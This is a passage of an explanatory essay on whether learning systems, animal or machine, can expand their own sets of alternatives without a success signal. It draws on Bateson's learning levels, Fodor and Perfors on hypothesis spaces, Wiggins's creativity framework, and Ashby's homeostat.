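# Can a learning system revise its own choice spaces without an evaluative signal of success?

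## What it means for a learner to revise its choice space

A learner's choice space is the set of alternatives it can select from at a given time. If a commuter knows two routes to work and finds out which is quicker, she has learned to choose better within a choice space of two. If she discovers a third route and remembers it, her choice space has grown, even if she never decides that the new route is better than the others. Most research on learning, in animals and in machines, concerns better choice within a fixed set. It is less clear what changing the set requires. In particular, it is unclear whether a system can change its set without an evaluative signal of success, such as a reward, a correct answer or a passed test, and whether such a change counts as learning.

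A strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014 added a new route to many commuters' choices. It closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow commuters who had made the identical morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. On 14 February, a week after normal service returned, the share making a different journey was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among those the strike had displaced than among the rest, depending on the method used to identify displaced commuters. One traveller from Sydenham to Canary Wharf tried starting from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the old and new routes for a while, and then settled on the new one.

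The closures introduced this traveller to a new route without giving her any evaluation of the old one, which was merely unavailable. Her decision to keep using the new route presumably did depend on an evaluation, such as a comparison of time or comfort. But travel records show only which stations she used, not which ones she considered, so she may have known about Elverson Road all along and wrongly dismissed it. In that case her choice space never changed, and the strike only led her to correct her estimate of one option in it.

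### Levels of learning and orders of error

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson gave the distinction its best-known form in "The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication", a 1964 essay collected in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). Visser (2003), in *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind*, traces the idea to an earlier conversation with the psychologist Lawrence Frank, who told Bateson that laboratory animals become "test-wise", meaning that after a series of experiments they pick up new tasks faster than naive animals do. In a 1942 paper, Bateson called ordinary improvement at a task proto-learning and improvement in the learning itself deutero-learning. A graph of proto-learning plots correct responses against trials within an experiment, while a graph of deutero-learning plots the score after a fixed number of trials against the number of experiments the animal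 has been through.

The 1964 essay replaces this pair with a hierarchy, whose levels Bateson defines by kinds of error. The lowest level is zero learning, in which trial and error cannot correct the response to a stimulus. His extreme case is the "player" in John von Neumann's theory of games, a mathematical fiction that carries out every computation the game requires and always acts on the result. The player may make the move that was most probably right and later discover that it was wrong. But it had already used all the available information correctly, so the discovery doesn't affect its future play. When the same problem recurs, it repeats the same computations over the same set of alternatives and makes the same move. It will even explore, or play at random in a game of matching pennies, if it calculates that doing so is advantageous. Exploration alone is therefore not evidence of anything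 above zero learning.

A real organism can misuse information in ways that the player cannot. Events around it may indicate both which set of alternatives it should choose from and which member of that set it should choose. It can therefore make two orders of error, choosing the wrong member of the right set or choosing from the wrong set altogether. Bateson adds a case in which the two sets overlap. If the organism happens to choose the right act from the wrong set, the act's success reinforces the mistake about the set.

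The levels follow from the errors.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero learning | Nothing; the response is not subject to correction | A worker hears the factory whistle and knows that it is noon |
| Learning I | The choice, within an unchanged set of alternatives | A dog comes to salivate at a buzzer |
| Learning II | The set from which the learner chooses, or the way it divides experience into contexts | An animal whose trainers keep swapping the meanings of two stimuli needs fewer trials after each swap |
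| Learning III | The system of such sets | A person's character reorganises in psychotherapy or religious conversion |

Bateson also mentions a Learning IV, which he thought probably occurs in no adult organism on earth. He thought Learning III was rare in people and sometimes dangerous to them. He writes mostly about Learning II, and his main example is a porpoise that began to invent new tricks once its trainers stopped rewarding the old ones.

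Learning II includes more than revising a choice space. Much of the evidence for it, such as the swapped stimuli in the table, concerns how an animal interprets its situation. Harry Harlow's monkeys, for example, solved new puzzles faster after practicing on similar ones, but a monkey can improve in this way without gaining any new moves.

The second difficulty with the definition is that Bateson calls Learning II a "corrective" change in the set of alternatives. That seems to make Learning II impossible without a signal of error, since a correction implies that the old set was wrong by some standard. But he also uses the term for changes that need not be corrections. An animal with long experience of Pavlovian experiments, where food arrives whatever the animal does, may treat a new situation the same way. He counts this as Learning II even if the new situation rewards action, so that the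 animal learns more slowly than it otherwise would have. Elsewhere in the essay he holds that what an organism acquires in Learning II is neither true nor false. It is therefore safer to leave correction out of the definition and say that a learner revises its choice space when there is a lasting change in which alternatives are available to it.

Bateson's levels of learning have had admirers in family therapy, education and management, but little testing. In *Bateson's Levels Of Learning*, Tosey (2006) found that commentators either rejected Bateson outright or worked with his ideas appreciatively, and rarely evaluated them. He also objects to treating higher levels as better, because the levels operate at the same time and a pattern acquired at Learning II can hinder a learner for life. Bateson recognized that his scheme depends on treating situations as repeatable, since otherwise one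 could redescribe every case of learning as zero learning.

### What the alternatives are in machine learning

In machine learning, an engineer usually writes down the choice space, which makes it easier to inspect than a commuter's. The simplest alternatives are actions. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take, and *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) notes that applications had been limited to settings with a fixed set of actions. It mentions one exception, systems that build "options", which are routines composed of simpler actions and are in essence new actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) writes the growth of an action set as a union. If a system has the set *A* and a new batch of actions *A*ₖ appears, its set becomes *A* ∪ *A*ₖ, while the rest of the problem stays the same. In this scheme, the new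 actions come from outside, and the system learns how to use them.

Some recent systems create new actions for themselves. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) defines a language-model agent's action space as the text it can produce and the operations it can carry out, such as a web search, and allows one operation to stand for a sequence of simpler ones. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that write a new Python function when their existing tools fall short, and generate test cases for it before using it. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance* (2026) describes an agent that starts with a few basic actions, including one that creates new actions, and runs test queries with and without each addition. Both kinds of agent clearly enlarge their own action sets, but they are poor evidence that a system can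 do so without evaluation, because both test what they add.

A hypothesis class is the set of functions or models that a learner can output. For example, a learner that can output only straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, cannot exactly fit the three data points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line with the smallest total squared error is *y* = 2/3, and its error is 2/3. Adding a term *cx*² expands the class to include *y* = *x*², which passes through all three points. A learner can therefore go wrong by choosing a bad value of *a* within the class, or because the class itself is restricted to lines. Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke (2022), in *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems*, describe the usual division of labour, in which a designer picks the model and an algorithm fits its free parameters. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, the system takes over part of the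 designer's job.

Categories can be alternatives too. A program that sorts photos into cats and dogs has to put a photo of a fox in one category or the other. It revises its categories if it adds a third, and it can do this without having a name for the new one.

A learner's choice space can consist of goals. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a language-model agent with a goal space as well as an action space. Each episode begins with a goal drawn from the goal space and stated in ordinary language, which the agent then pursues. A kitchen robot whose goal space contains only "wash the cup" and "dry the cup" could improve at both for years and never aim to stack the cups, even if its arm could stack them.

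The last kind is the update rule, the procedure by which a learner changes in response to data. A simple rule is to move each parameter by 0.1 times the slope of the error, in the direction that reduces the error. A learner that could replace this rule with another would be choosing among ways of learning. *Descriptions of Objectives and Processes of Mechanical Learning* (2017) classifies machines by what they can change about themselves. A level 0 machine cannot change how it processes its input, while a level 1 machine can do so through a fixed learning mechanism. In a level 2 machine the learning mechanism can also change, but the process that changes it is fixed. The levels continue upwards, each with some part that stays fixed.

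A claim that a system has changed its choice space is incomplete unless it specifies which space. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a parallel. It treats learning as a search over a "basis", a set of fixed behaviours. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains, a learner switches between these behaviours as it gains experience, and it stops learning if it settles on one permanently. The same agent may count as a perpetual learner relative to one basis but not another.

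### The range of signals

Suppose a robot arm generates new movements and has to choose which ones to keep. It could use any of the following criteria, ordered from the one that carries the most information about success at a task to one that carries none.

| Signal | The arm keeps a new movement if |
|---|---|
| Success signal | the movement puts the cup on the shelf |
| Prediction error or fit | practising the movement makes the arm's predictions more accurate |
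| Internal measure, such as novelty | the movement differs enough from those already in the repertoire |
| Survival limit | the movement does not break the arm |
| No signal | the arm has generated it |

Information can also widen a choice space without being an evaluative signal. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* describes an experiment in which participants had to stabilise a Lego roof, and each piece they added cost them ten cents. Only 40 of 98 people thought of removing the one block causing the problem, compared with 60 of 99 when the instructions added that removing pieces was free. The added instruction did not evaluate anyone's attempt. It mentioned a price, so it was not perfectly neutral, but the underlying paper, *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), attributes the general pattern to people's failure to search for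 subtractive changes unless something cues them.

The dispute over learning without evaluation is partly about what counts as evaluative. An evaluative signal is information the system uses that rates something it did, or could do, as better or worse by some standard. Rewards clearly qualify. Prediction error does too, because accuracy is a standard, although it may be unrelated to any task the system faces. Novelty is harder to classify. The arm ranks its movements by how new they are and keeps the newest, which looks like grading, but a new movement can be useless, and being new is not success at anything in particular.

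Survival is harder to classify, because whether it is an evaluative signal depends on what one takes the learner to be. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) counts death as a penalty and food as a reward, and presents both evolution and individual learning as dependent on such feedback. Counting death as a penalty is reasonable if the learner is the species, whose make-up changes as some of its members die, but an individual animal learns nothing from its own death.

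Whether an outcome counts as a success can also depend on what is being evaluated. Bateson points out that a rat that gets hurt investigating a strange object will learn to avoid that object but will keep exploring. Exploration serves to find out which objects are dangerous, so the painful encounter was a success as exploration.

If every quantity that affects what a system keeps is evaluative, then any system that uses a test to decide which variations to keep has an evaluative signal, and learning by selection without one is impossible by definition. If only task rewards and similar signals are evaluative, a robot that collects novel movements already shows that a system can revise its choice space without evaluation. Both definitions settle the question too easily. Naming the signal in each case and asking what would happen to the revision if that signal were removed is more informative.

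### Change, improvement and learning

Whether a choice space has changed is a factual question once the space is specified. One can answer it by comparing the alternatives available before and after, and checking that any difference lasts. An arm that makes an odd movement once by accident and cannot repeat it has not revised its choice space.

Judging whether the change was also an improvement requires a standard, but the standard need not belong to the learner. An experimenter can take a robot arm that has collected movements for their novelty alone and score it on stacking cups, a task that played no part in the collecting. If the arm does better than before, it has improved without any internal signal of success. It could also do worse, since a larger repertoire takes longer to search.

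Whether the change counts as learning depends on the definition, and published definitions differ on whether learning requires improvement. Mayer and colleagues include improvement by defining learning as a task whose goal is to do the same or similar tasks more efficiently and effectively the next time. *Mesarovician Abstract Learning Systems* (2021) presents a formal theory that describes learning systems at several levels of detail. The most elementary description treats a learning system as a relation between inputs and outputs, and goal-seeking appears only in a more detailed one. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines a learner as an agent that keeps searching its basis, and considers the agent's quality only when defining which problems call for such learners.

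Whether the animal that came out of its Pavlovian experiments expecting food whatever it did has learned depends on which of these definitions we use. It now interprets situations differently, which makes it slower at tasks that reward action. Bateson calls this change learning, but by the standard of Mayer and colleagues the animal has learned nothing, or at least nothing that helps with its current tasks.

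## Whether every revision is a choice within a larger fixed space

To say that a learner has gained new alternatives is to assume that it didn't have them before. There is a general argument that in some sense it always did:

1. If rules govern a system, it also follows a rule when it changes its options. The rule may make use of random numbers and of information from outside.
2. This rule and the system's starting state together determine every option the system could ever come to have, over all the inputs it might receive.
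3. Whatever the system does, it therefore ends up with options from this larger set, and the larger set never changes.

The argument redescribes every revision of a choice space as a choice within a bigger one. For example, the program that sorts photos into cats and dogs might open a new category whenever a photo differs from all earlier ones by more than a certain amount. That rule already determines every set of categories that any sequence of photos could produce. When the program adds a third category for a photo of a fox, it only moves from one of these sets to another.

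The argument is logically hard to fault, but the larger set can be strange because it describes the learner's surroundings as much as the learner. A commuter's set contains every route that any strike, flood or friend's advice might ever lead her to take. If engineers send a system new actions, its set contains every action that an engineer might one day write.

Bateson noticed that a similar redescription would also do away with ordinary learning. When we say that a dog has learned to salivate at a buzzer, we assume that it hears the same buzzer in the same context on two occasions and responds differently. If we instead count the dog's training as part of the later situation, the two situations differ. We can then say that the dog's nervous circuits were fixed from the beginning so that it would not salivate in the first situation and would salivate in the second. On this description, the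 dog has told two situations apart, and its response to each was "soldered in". Bateson adds that we would then have to answer every question about whether a behaviour is learned or innate in favour of genetics.

So anyone who uses the redescription argument to deny that learners can gain new options should, by the same reasoning, deny that the dog learned anything, which few people would accept. The argument gives no reason to think gaining options is more doubtful than getting better at choosing among them.

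Bateson's own response was to treat repeatable contexts as a hypothesis about animals, not only as a convenience for the people describing them. He supposed that an animal divides its experience into situations that it treats as the same or different. A laboratory dog, for example, may recognise from the harness that another experiment is about to begin. If that is right, there is a fact about which alternatives the dog is choosing among, and it doesn't depend on how an observer describes them.

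### Fodor's argument about concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about concepts in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Suppose people learn concepts by forming hypotheses and testing them. A child who learns what a carburetor is must test the hypothesis that a certain object is a carburetor, and she can't state this hypothesis without already having the concept. Testing can tell her which of her concepts a word stands for, but it can't give her a concept that goes beyond what she could already express. As Perfors (2012) explains in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, Fodor made an exception for concepts that people can build out of others, but he thought that most concepts with a word of their own can't be built this way. He concluded that even the concepts of a carburetor and a grandmother are innate.

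An example from Perfors makes the limits of hypothesis testing easy to see. A friend has two bags of jellybeans. Bag A contains one black, one red and two yellow beans, and bag B contains two yellow ones. He picks a bag at random and draws a yellow bean from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives bag B a probability of

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

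If he puts the bean back and draws yellow twice more, the probability rises to 8/9. But if the next bean is green, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, because both hypotheses give a green bean a probability of zero. The learner needs a hypothesis about some other bag, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply one.

Perfors thinks Fodor's point is true but trivial, because it conflates two ways of having a hypothesis. A learner's latent hypothesis space contains everything it is able to represent. Its explicit hypothesis space contains the hypotheses it has constructed and can compare, use or reject. She compares the latent space to all the documents one could type on an English typewriter with unlimited paper. These include *The Tempest* but no poem in Russian and no painting by Vermeer. The explicit space corresponds to the documents someone has typed so far, which are the only ones a reader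 can edit or burn. Similarly, a learner that can represent bags of any colours has always had "a bag with a green bean in it" in its latent space, but it can't test that hypothesis until it has constructed it.

On this view, learning consists of constructing and testing hypotheses, and never adds anything to the latent space. Perfors defends this with her own version of the redescription argument. Any explanation of how a hypothesis gets into the latent space would refer to some process, and that process would define a larger latent space. The only alternative is that hypotheses appear for no explicable reason. She concludes that every learner has a built-in latent space, including neural networks, whose architecture and learning rules define one implicitly.

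The remaining case is revision of the explicit space, where it matters whether anything evaluates the new hypotheses. Perfors writes that hypotheses become explicit through testing at a higher level, which suggests that a test comes first. But her examples of how a model constructs hypotheses, such as pressing the typewriter's keys in a different order or adding to or subtracting from the average of an existing bell curve, involve no test. A typist who hits keys at random produces new documents without anyone grading them. Nearly all of them will be worthless, which is why most Bayesian models guide their search. This is a reason to want evaluation, but it doesn't show that new hypotheses require it.

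Perfors also describes learners that work at several levels. An English typewriter is one of many possible typewriters, and switching to a Cyrillic one makes it possible to type Russian poems. Similarly, some Bayesian models compare different shapes of curve as well as different averages. Such a model can arrive at hypotheses that look entirely new from the lower level, although the modeller supplied the list of shapes. Perfors reports that learning in these larger spaces doesn't always take more data.

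The psychologist Susan Carey has a more ambitious reply to Fodor, which she calls bootstrapping. Her best-known example is counting. Young children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean, so at first the words are placeholders whose only content is their order. Later they notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object to a collection. According to Carey, they then have a concept of number that none of their innate systems could express.

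*Beyond the mirror* (2024), part of a line of criticism associated with the philosopher Mark Bickhard, rejects this. It objects that Carey's account begins with innate representations and treats each one as a code for something. Such codes have to get their content from other representations, so recoding never produces new content. For example, if a telegraph operator writes the letter S as three dots, the dots mean exactly what the letter meant. But the same passage points out that the operator can send the dots, though not the letter, down a telegraph wire. Even if the critics are right that no new content appears, the operator has gained an option. Carey's child might likewise be able to do new things with numbers, such as checking whether two distant flocks are equal in size, even if her concept of number was in some sense latent from birth.

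### Boden, Wiggins and search one level up

A similar problem arises in research on creativity. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished exploratory creativity, which means finding new things within an accepted way of thinking, from transformational creativity, which means changing the rules that define that way of thinking. One of her examples of the latter is August Kekulé's discovery that benzene is a ring. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms form chains, and he allowed for rings as well.

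In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Wiggins (2006) restates Boden's distinction with four components. His main musical example is harmonising hymn tunes in the style of Bach.

| Component | What it does | In Bach-style harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Universe, *U* | Contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished | Any harmonisation at all, in any style |
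| Rules of the space, *R* | Pick out from *U* the conceptual space, *C* | The rules of the style |
| Traversal rules, *T* | Determine how a particular creator searches | An expert organist's technique, or a beginner's |
| Evaluation, *E* | Determines which results are valuable | Whatever makes one harmonisation better than another |

The universe contains everything from the start, so the redescription argument applies to it directly. Wiggins recognises that one could drop the distinction between *U* and *C* and treat all creativity as exploration. However, his framework also allows for concepts in the space that a given creator can't reach. The organist and the beginner work within the same rules, but the organist can produce harmonisations that the beginner's technique would never lead to. A creator can thus gain options without any change in *U*, either through a change in *R*, which alters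 what counts as a member of the space, or through a change in *T*, which alters what she can find there.

Wiggins treats both as search one level up. If the rules are written in some language, a system can search for new rules in that language, just as it searches for new harmonisations. Transformation is then exploration of a space of rules. The redescription argument holds here, since the space of rules is fixed too, but there is still a real difference between a system that only searches with its rules and one that can search for new rules. Search at the higher level isn't always more important. A change of rules might add only one dull concept to the space, while a search under the old rules might find something everyone else had missed.

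In the framework, evaluation can guide a creator's search, and it is used afterwards to select the valuable results. Wiggins also evaluates changes in the rules, counting a change as valuable if it makes available at least one new concept that is valuable by the existing standard. Kekulé's ring met this condition because chemists already judged proposed structures by how well they explained the chemical data, and the ring explained the data better than a chain did.

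But the rules can change without any of this. If a system replaces one of its rules at random, the conceptual space will usually change, and it may well get worse. Wiggins describes creators who stray outside the space by accident, which he calls aberration, because nothing guarantees that their technique will keep them within the rules. What the creator should do about it depends on the value of the results. If all of them are valuable, the rules should expand to include them. If only some are, the rules should expand to include those, and the technique should change so that it no longer produces the rest. If none are, only the technique needs to change. In this account, a system without *E* could still produce things outside its rules, but it would have no basis for deciding which of them the rules should include.

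Wiggins wouldn't call a purely accidental change of rules transformational creativity. He thinks a creator has to be in some sense aware of its rules to transform them, and he puts happy accidents in a separate category of "serendipitous" creativity. This limits what the term covers but doesn't bear on whether an accident can change the available alternatives.

### What is within reach on a budget

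The larger fixed space in these arguments is so large because it includes everything a learner could produce with unlimited time, memory and attempts. In the same sense, a typewriter with unlimited paper can produce *The Tempest*, though typing it still takes work. Real learners have limited time, memory and attempts, and within those limits the available alternatives can change even when the basic operations don't.

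Suppose a system builds programs from two instructions, "add 1" and "double". Each program starts with the number 1 and can run at most three instructions, so none can reach 64, which takes six doublings. Then suppose the system stores "double, double" as a single instruction called "quadruple". The limit is still three instructions, but a program can now reach 64 by quadrupling three times.

| Instructions | Programs of one to three instructions | Numbers within reach |
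|---|---|---|
| Add 1, double | 14 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| Add 1, double, quadruple | 39 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 20, 32, 64 |

Without the limit, the system can reach nothing new. It could always have reached any positive whole number by adding 1 often enough, and every program that uses "quadruple" is shorthand for a longer one that doesn't. With the limit, the number of reachable results has risen from seven to fifteen. Ullman and Tenenbaum (2020) explore a similar suggestion about infants, that what they know about objects, agents, space and time is a start-up library of programs built by evolution, and ask how children get beyond it.

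The system could store quadrupling without any signal that it is useful, for example by storing the last two instructions it happened to run as a new one. The new instruction would remain available, so the system could produce 64. Whether the addition is an improvement depends on the system's task. If the task is to produce 7, the system still can't do it, and it now has 39 programs to try instead of 14. Had it stored "double, add 1" instead, it could have produced 7 in two steps, by way of 3.

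*Wide Learning* (Chen, 2026) formally defines and demonstrates this kind of change. The definition concerns experiments, meaning anything a learner can do to obtain information. An experiment is within a learner's "effective epistemic reach" if the learner has at least a given probability of carrying it out within a given budget. The demonstration requires a probability of at least 0.95.

The learner's task is to find out a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1. It has five basic operations. It can read a ten-digit binary description of its world, query a public channel that contains no information about the bit, test whether an address is valid, probe an address, and commit to an answer. Only one of the 1,024 possible addresses is valid, and probing it reveals the bit. The valid address depends on the description *x* through a rule that the learner doesn't know:

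*a* = *Mx* ⊕ *b*

Here *M* is a ten-by-ten grid of zeros and ones, *b* is a string of ten zeros and ones, and the arithmetic is modulo 2, so each digit of the address depends on whether certain digits of the description contain an odd or even number of ones. The learner gets one attempt at the address, so before it has learned the rule, its chance of success is at most 1 in 1,024.

A calibration phase then provides sixteen descriptions with their valid addresses. Each digit of the address depends on eleven unknowns, ten from *M* and one from *b*, and Chen chose the sixteen descriptions so that they determine all of them. The learner solves the equations and can then compute the valid address for any description. In 2,560 test worlds with new descriptions, it always found the valid address and made no errors on the hidden bit. Without calibration, its error rate on the hidden bit was about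 one half. A comparison learner that could only reuse the sixteen calibration addresses never found a valid one.

Chen accepts the redescription argument's premise that a finite system can always be described as working behind some fixed interface broad enough to include everything it will ever do. But if we treated every program a system could express as equally available to it, we would lose distinctions that computer science depends on, such as the one between a computation that finishes in a second and one that would take longer than the age of the universe. Chen therefore holds the basic operations and the budget fixed and asks whether learning changes what the learner can reliably do.

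That seems the right question, though the demonstration is a very simple case. It contains no noise, and Chen gave the learner the correct form of rule in advance, so it only had to fill in the numbers. One can also describe the result as ordinary improvement. The learner could choose any of the 1,024 addresses both before and after calibration, so its set of addresses never changed and it only got better at picking one. The set of choices grows only if the alternatives are defined as experiments that the learner can rely on.

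The demonstration also depends on evaluation. The learner finds its sixteen valid addresses by exhaustive testing, which could take up to 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tests, and a test that reports whether an address is valid is a success signal. Without that test, the chance of success would stay at 1 in 1,024 unless someone supplied the valid addresses, which would amount to supplying correct answers. The arithmetic system could store "quadruple" without such a signal because it was only combining instructions it already knew would run, but which address is valid is a fact about the world that the learner had to discover.

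### Uses that nobody can list in advance

All of this assumes that a larger set exists, even if no one can write it down. The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman deny this for living things. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles an organism's surroundings present, given its goals. In *The world is not a theorem* (2021), Kauffman and Roli claim that set theory doesn't apply to affordances. If they are right, the redescription argument fails for organisms at its second step, because nothing would determine all the options in advance.

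Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue for this with everyday objects. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can power a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders, weigh down papers or crack coconuts with its hard corners. We can't deduce one use from another, because each depends on different properties of the object. The uses also have no order that would let us work through them. The paper claims only that nobody can list the uses beforehand, not that there are infinitely many.

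They then argue that algorithms can't find new uses in the way organisms can. An algorithm works on an ontology, a predefined stock of objects, properties and operations, and can only derive what the ontology already implies. They compare this to a box of Lego bricks, which can be combined in a vast number of ways, but only as the shapes of the bricks allow. A child with sticky tape and a cutter can ignore those constraints, and there is no longer a definite list of what she might build. They conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not computable and that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, is impossible as long as AI research relies on algorithms.

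The examples support the claim that nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, but a fixed process could still generate them. Perfors points out that a latent space exists as soon as some procedure defines it, whether or not anyone can list its contents. We can't list everything that people will ever write on typewriters, yet the keys determine what can be typed. Similarly, a robot's motors determine which movements it can make, including bringing a coconut down on the corner of an engine block. The robot doesn't need an entry for "coconut cracker" to make that movement.

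The paper discusses a robot of this kind. It accepts that the robot, moving at random, might hit the engine block and so discover that the block is hard and sharp. It objects that the robot would have no way of knowing that this property matters or that it was getting closer to its goal, and that several such discoveries might have to be combined before any nut cracks. Reaching the goal would therefore depend on blind luck and take an unknown length of time. This may well be true, but it shows only that the solution is out of reach in a realistic amount of time, not that it lies outside everything the robot could do.

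The claim is also hard to falsify. In Avida, a computer simulation of evolution, digital organisms have evolved into parasites that feed on one another. Roli and colleagues don't count this as real novelty, because the simulation's initial set-up implicitly allowed for it. By that standard no program could ever produce anything new, since its set-up must have allowed for whatever it did. One could say the same of the Caledonian crows they cite as inventive problem-solvers, since a crow's nervous system must allow for whatever the crow does. Roli and colleagues would reply that a crow is an autonomous agent that maintains itself and has needs of its own, while an algorithm has no needs. But that is a different argument, about agency, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can list the uses of things.

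A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* also disputes the argument about agency. Roli and colleagues hold that an AI system's output depends entirely on its input, while an organism also acts out of its own history. The commenter replies that a language model carries its history in its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and in the text it is currently working with. This answers the point about history but not the one about needs. Jaeger has since stated the conclusion more cautiously, calling general intelligence within the algorithmic framework "extremely unlikely" rather than impossible (Jaeger, 2023). He still thinks that living things, unlike AI, can judge which problems are relevant in the first place, according to the notes to a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

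Even if Roli and colleagues are right that an organism's possibilities are open-ended, their account doesn't describe revision without evaluation. They say that an organism finds new uses for things because it has goals and can tell what is good or bad for it. They also argue that if a deep-learning system looked for new categories in data with no goal or hypothesis to guide it, every accidental regularity would count as a discovery.

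### Revision relative to a budget and a level

The redescription argument leaves room for revision in a relative sense. A system revises its choice space, relative to a budget and a level of description, if there is a lasting change in the alternatives it can reliably reach within that budget, described at that level. After the strike, the route from Elverson Road was among those the commuter could choose from in the minute before she left the house. If she had never thought of it before, it had not been among them, although she could always have travelled that way in the sense that the station existed and her ticket was valid.

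This definition gives a fair comparison only if the budget is the same before and after, and realistic for the situation in which the system has to choose. If the budget is small enough, almost anything counts as a revision, including remembering a forgotten route. If the budget grows between the two measurements, getting a faster processor counts as a revision. In the arithmetic example, raising the limit from three instructions to six would have brought 64 within reach without the system having learned anything.

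The level of description isn't arbitrary either, since Bateson's point about the dog suggests using the level at which the system itself makes its choices. A commuter chooses between routes, so it would be wrong to say that she gained nothing from a new route just because she already knew how to take each step. For a robot that selects among stored movements, the relevant alternatives are those movements, even though each is a sequence of motor commands that the robot could always have issued.

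This also explains why von Neumann's player, Bateson's extreme case of zero learning, can never revise its choice space by itself. It has unlimited computation, so every combination of its basic moves is available from the start, and storing one under a new name would not help it. It would get a new option only if someone changed the rules of the game.

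## Revision set off by failure

The simplest way for a system to revise its own organisation is to make random changes when something goes wrong and stop once the problem is gone. This requires one monitored quantity with limits, a set of alternative settings, and a switch that keeps changing the setting while the quantity is outside its limits. The system needs no information about which setting would work or why the current one doesn't.

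The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, proposed that animals learn in this way. One of his examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When the biologist Herbert Jennings released a cloud of red particles into the water around one, it carried on as normal at first. Then it bent to one side, briefly reversed the current that carries food to its mouth, and finally contracted into its tube. If the particles were still there when it came out, it skipped the earlier steps and contracted again. Eventually it broke loose and swam away to make a new tube elsewhere. Jennings concluded that an organism that is being injured keeps changing its behaviour until one of the changes happens to bring relief. Ashby agreed but noticed that Jennings had given no physical explanation for this, so he built a machine that behaved the same way.

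### Ashby's homeostat

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet's position determines how much current the unit sends to the other three, where coils use the current to push the magnets. Each incoming current first passes through two components, one that sets the direction of the push and one that sets its strength.

The first feedback loop runs through the magnets. If someone pushes magnet 1 to the left, its unit's current changes and moves the other three magnets. The currents in their units then change too, and act on magnet 1 in turn. Depending on the settings of direction and strength, these effects either return all four magnets to the centre or make them swing away from it faster and faster.

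The second loop changes the settings:

1. A magnet swings about 45° from its central position.
2. This closes a relay in its unit.
3. The relay moves a stepping switch to the next of 25 positions. Each position has its own values for the directions and strengths, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers.
4. If the magnet is still too far out two or three seconds later, the switch moves again.
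5. When the magnet comes back within the limit, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is.

Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby called a system with both loops "ultrastable". Di Paolo (2006) describes the second loop as secondary feedback that can move the system from an unstable pattern of behaviour to a stable one.

In one run with a single unit, Ashby twice reversed the connection between its output and its input. The first time, the magnet became unstable, the switch moved once, and the new position happened to be stable. The second time, three positions failed before the fourth worked. In another run, he joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The homeostat reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place, and when he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable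 again.

Ashby compares the homeostat with an autopilot connected backwards to a plane's ailerons. An ordinary autopilot would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. A homeostat would also make the roll worse, but only until the roll was large enough to trip the relay.

The redescription argument applies to the homeostat, since its 390,625 combinations never change. Ashby took up a similar puzzle, whether a fully determinate machine can change spontaneously, and answered that it depends on which parts we observe. A single fixed rule governs the magnets and switches together, but if we watch only the magnets, we see one way of responding to a push replace another. At that level the homeostat does revise its responses, but it doesn't keep the old ones. If it adapts to one environment and then to a second, it has to start from scratch when the first returns. Ashby contrasts this with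 a child, who can learn what two times three is without forgetting what two times two is.

The relay provides an evaluative signal because it divides the magnet's positions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If it never closed, the settings would never change. If it were stuck closed, the switches would move every few seconds and leave good settings as readily as bad ones. Random change therefore doesn't require evaluation, but settling on a good setting does. A machine that moved its switches once on a timer and then stopped would make a lasting change without evaluation, but the new setting would be good only by chance.

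Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who lacked a signal of this kind. She was otherwise healthy but had been unable to feel pain since birth. As a small child she crawled on rocks at the seaside until the skin came off her hands and knees, and her mother several times smelled burning and found her leaning against the hot stove. Because she felt no pain, nothing made her change what she was doing. But this is a single case and concerns one kind of correction, and she presumably learned many other things in the ordinary way.

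### A thousand parts that must all be right

Random search for a stable setting is practical with four magnets, but Ashby knew it would not work for anything like a brain. Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and a machine takes one second on average to find a setting that suits one environment. Finding a setting that suits three environments at once would take 100 seconds on average, and finding one that suits twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

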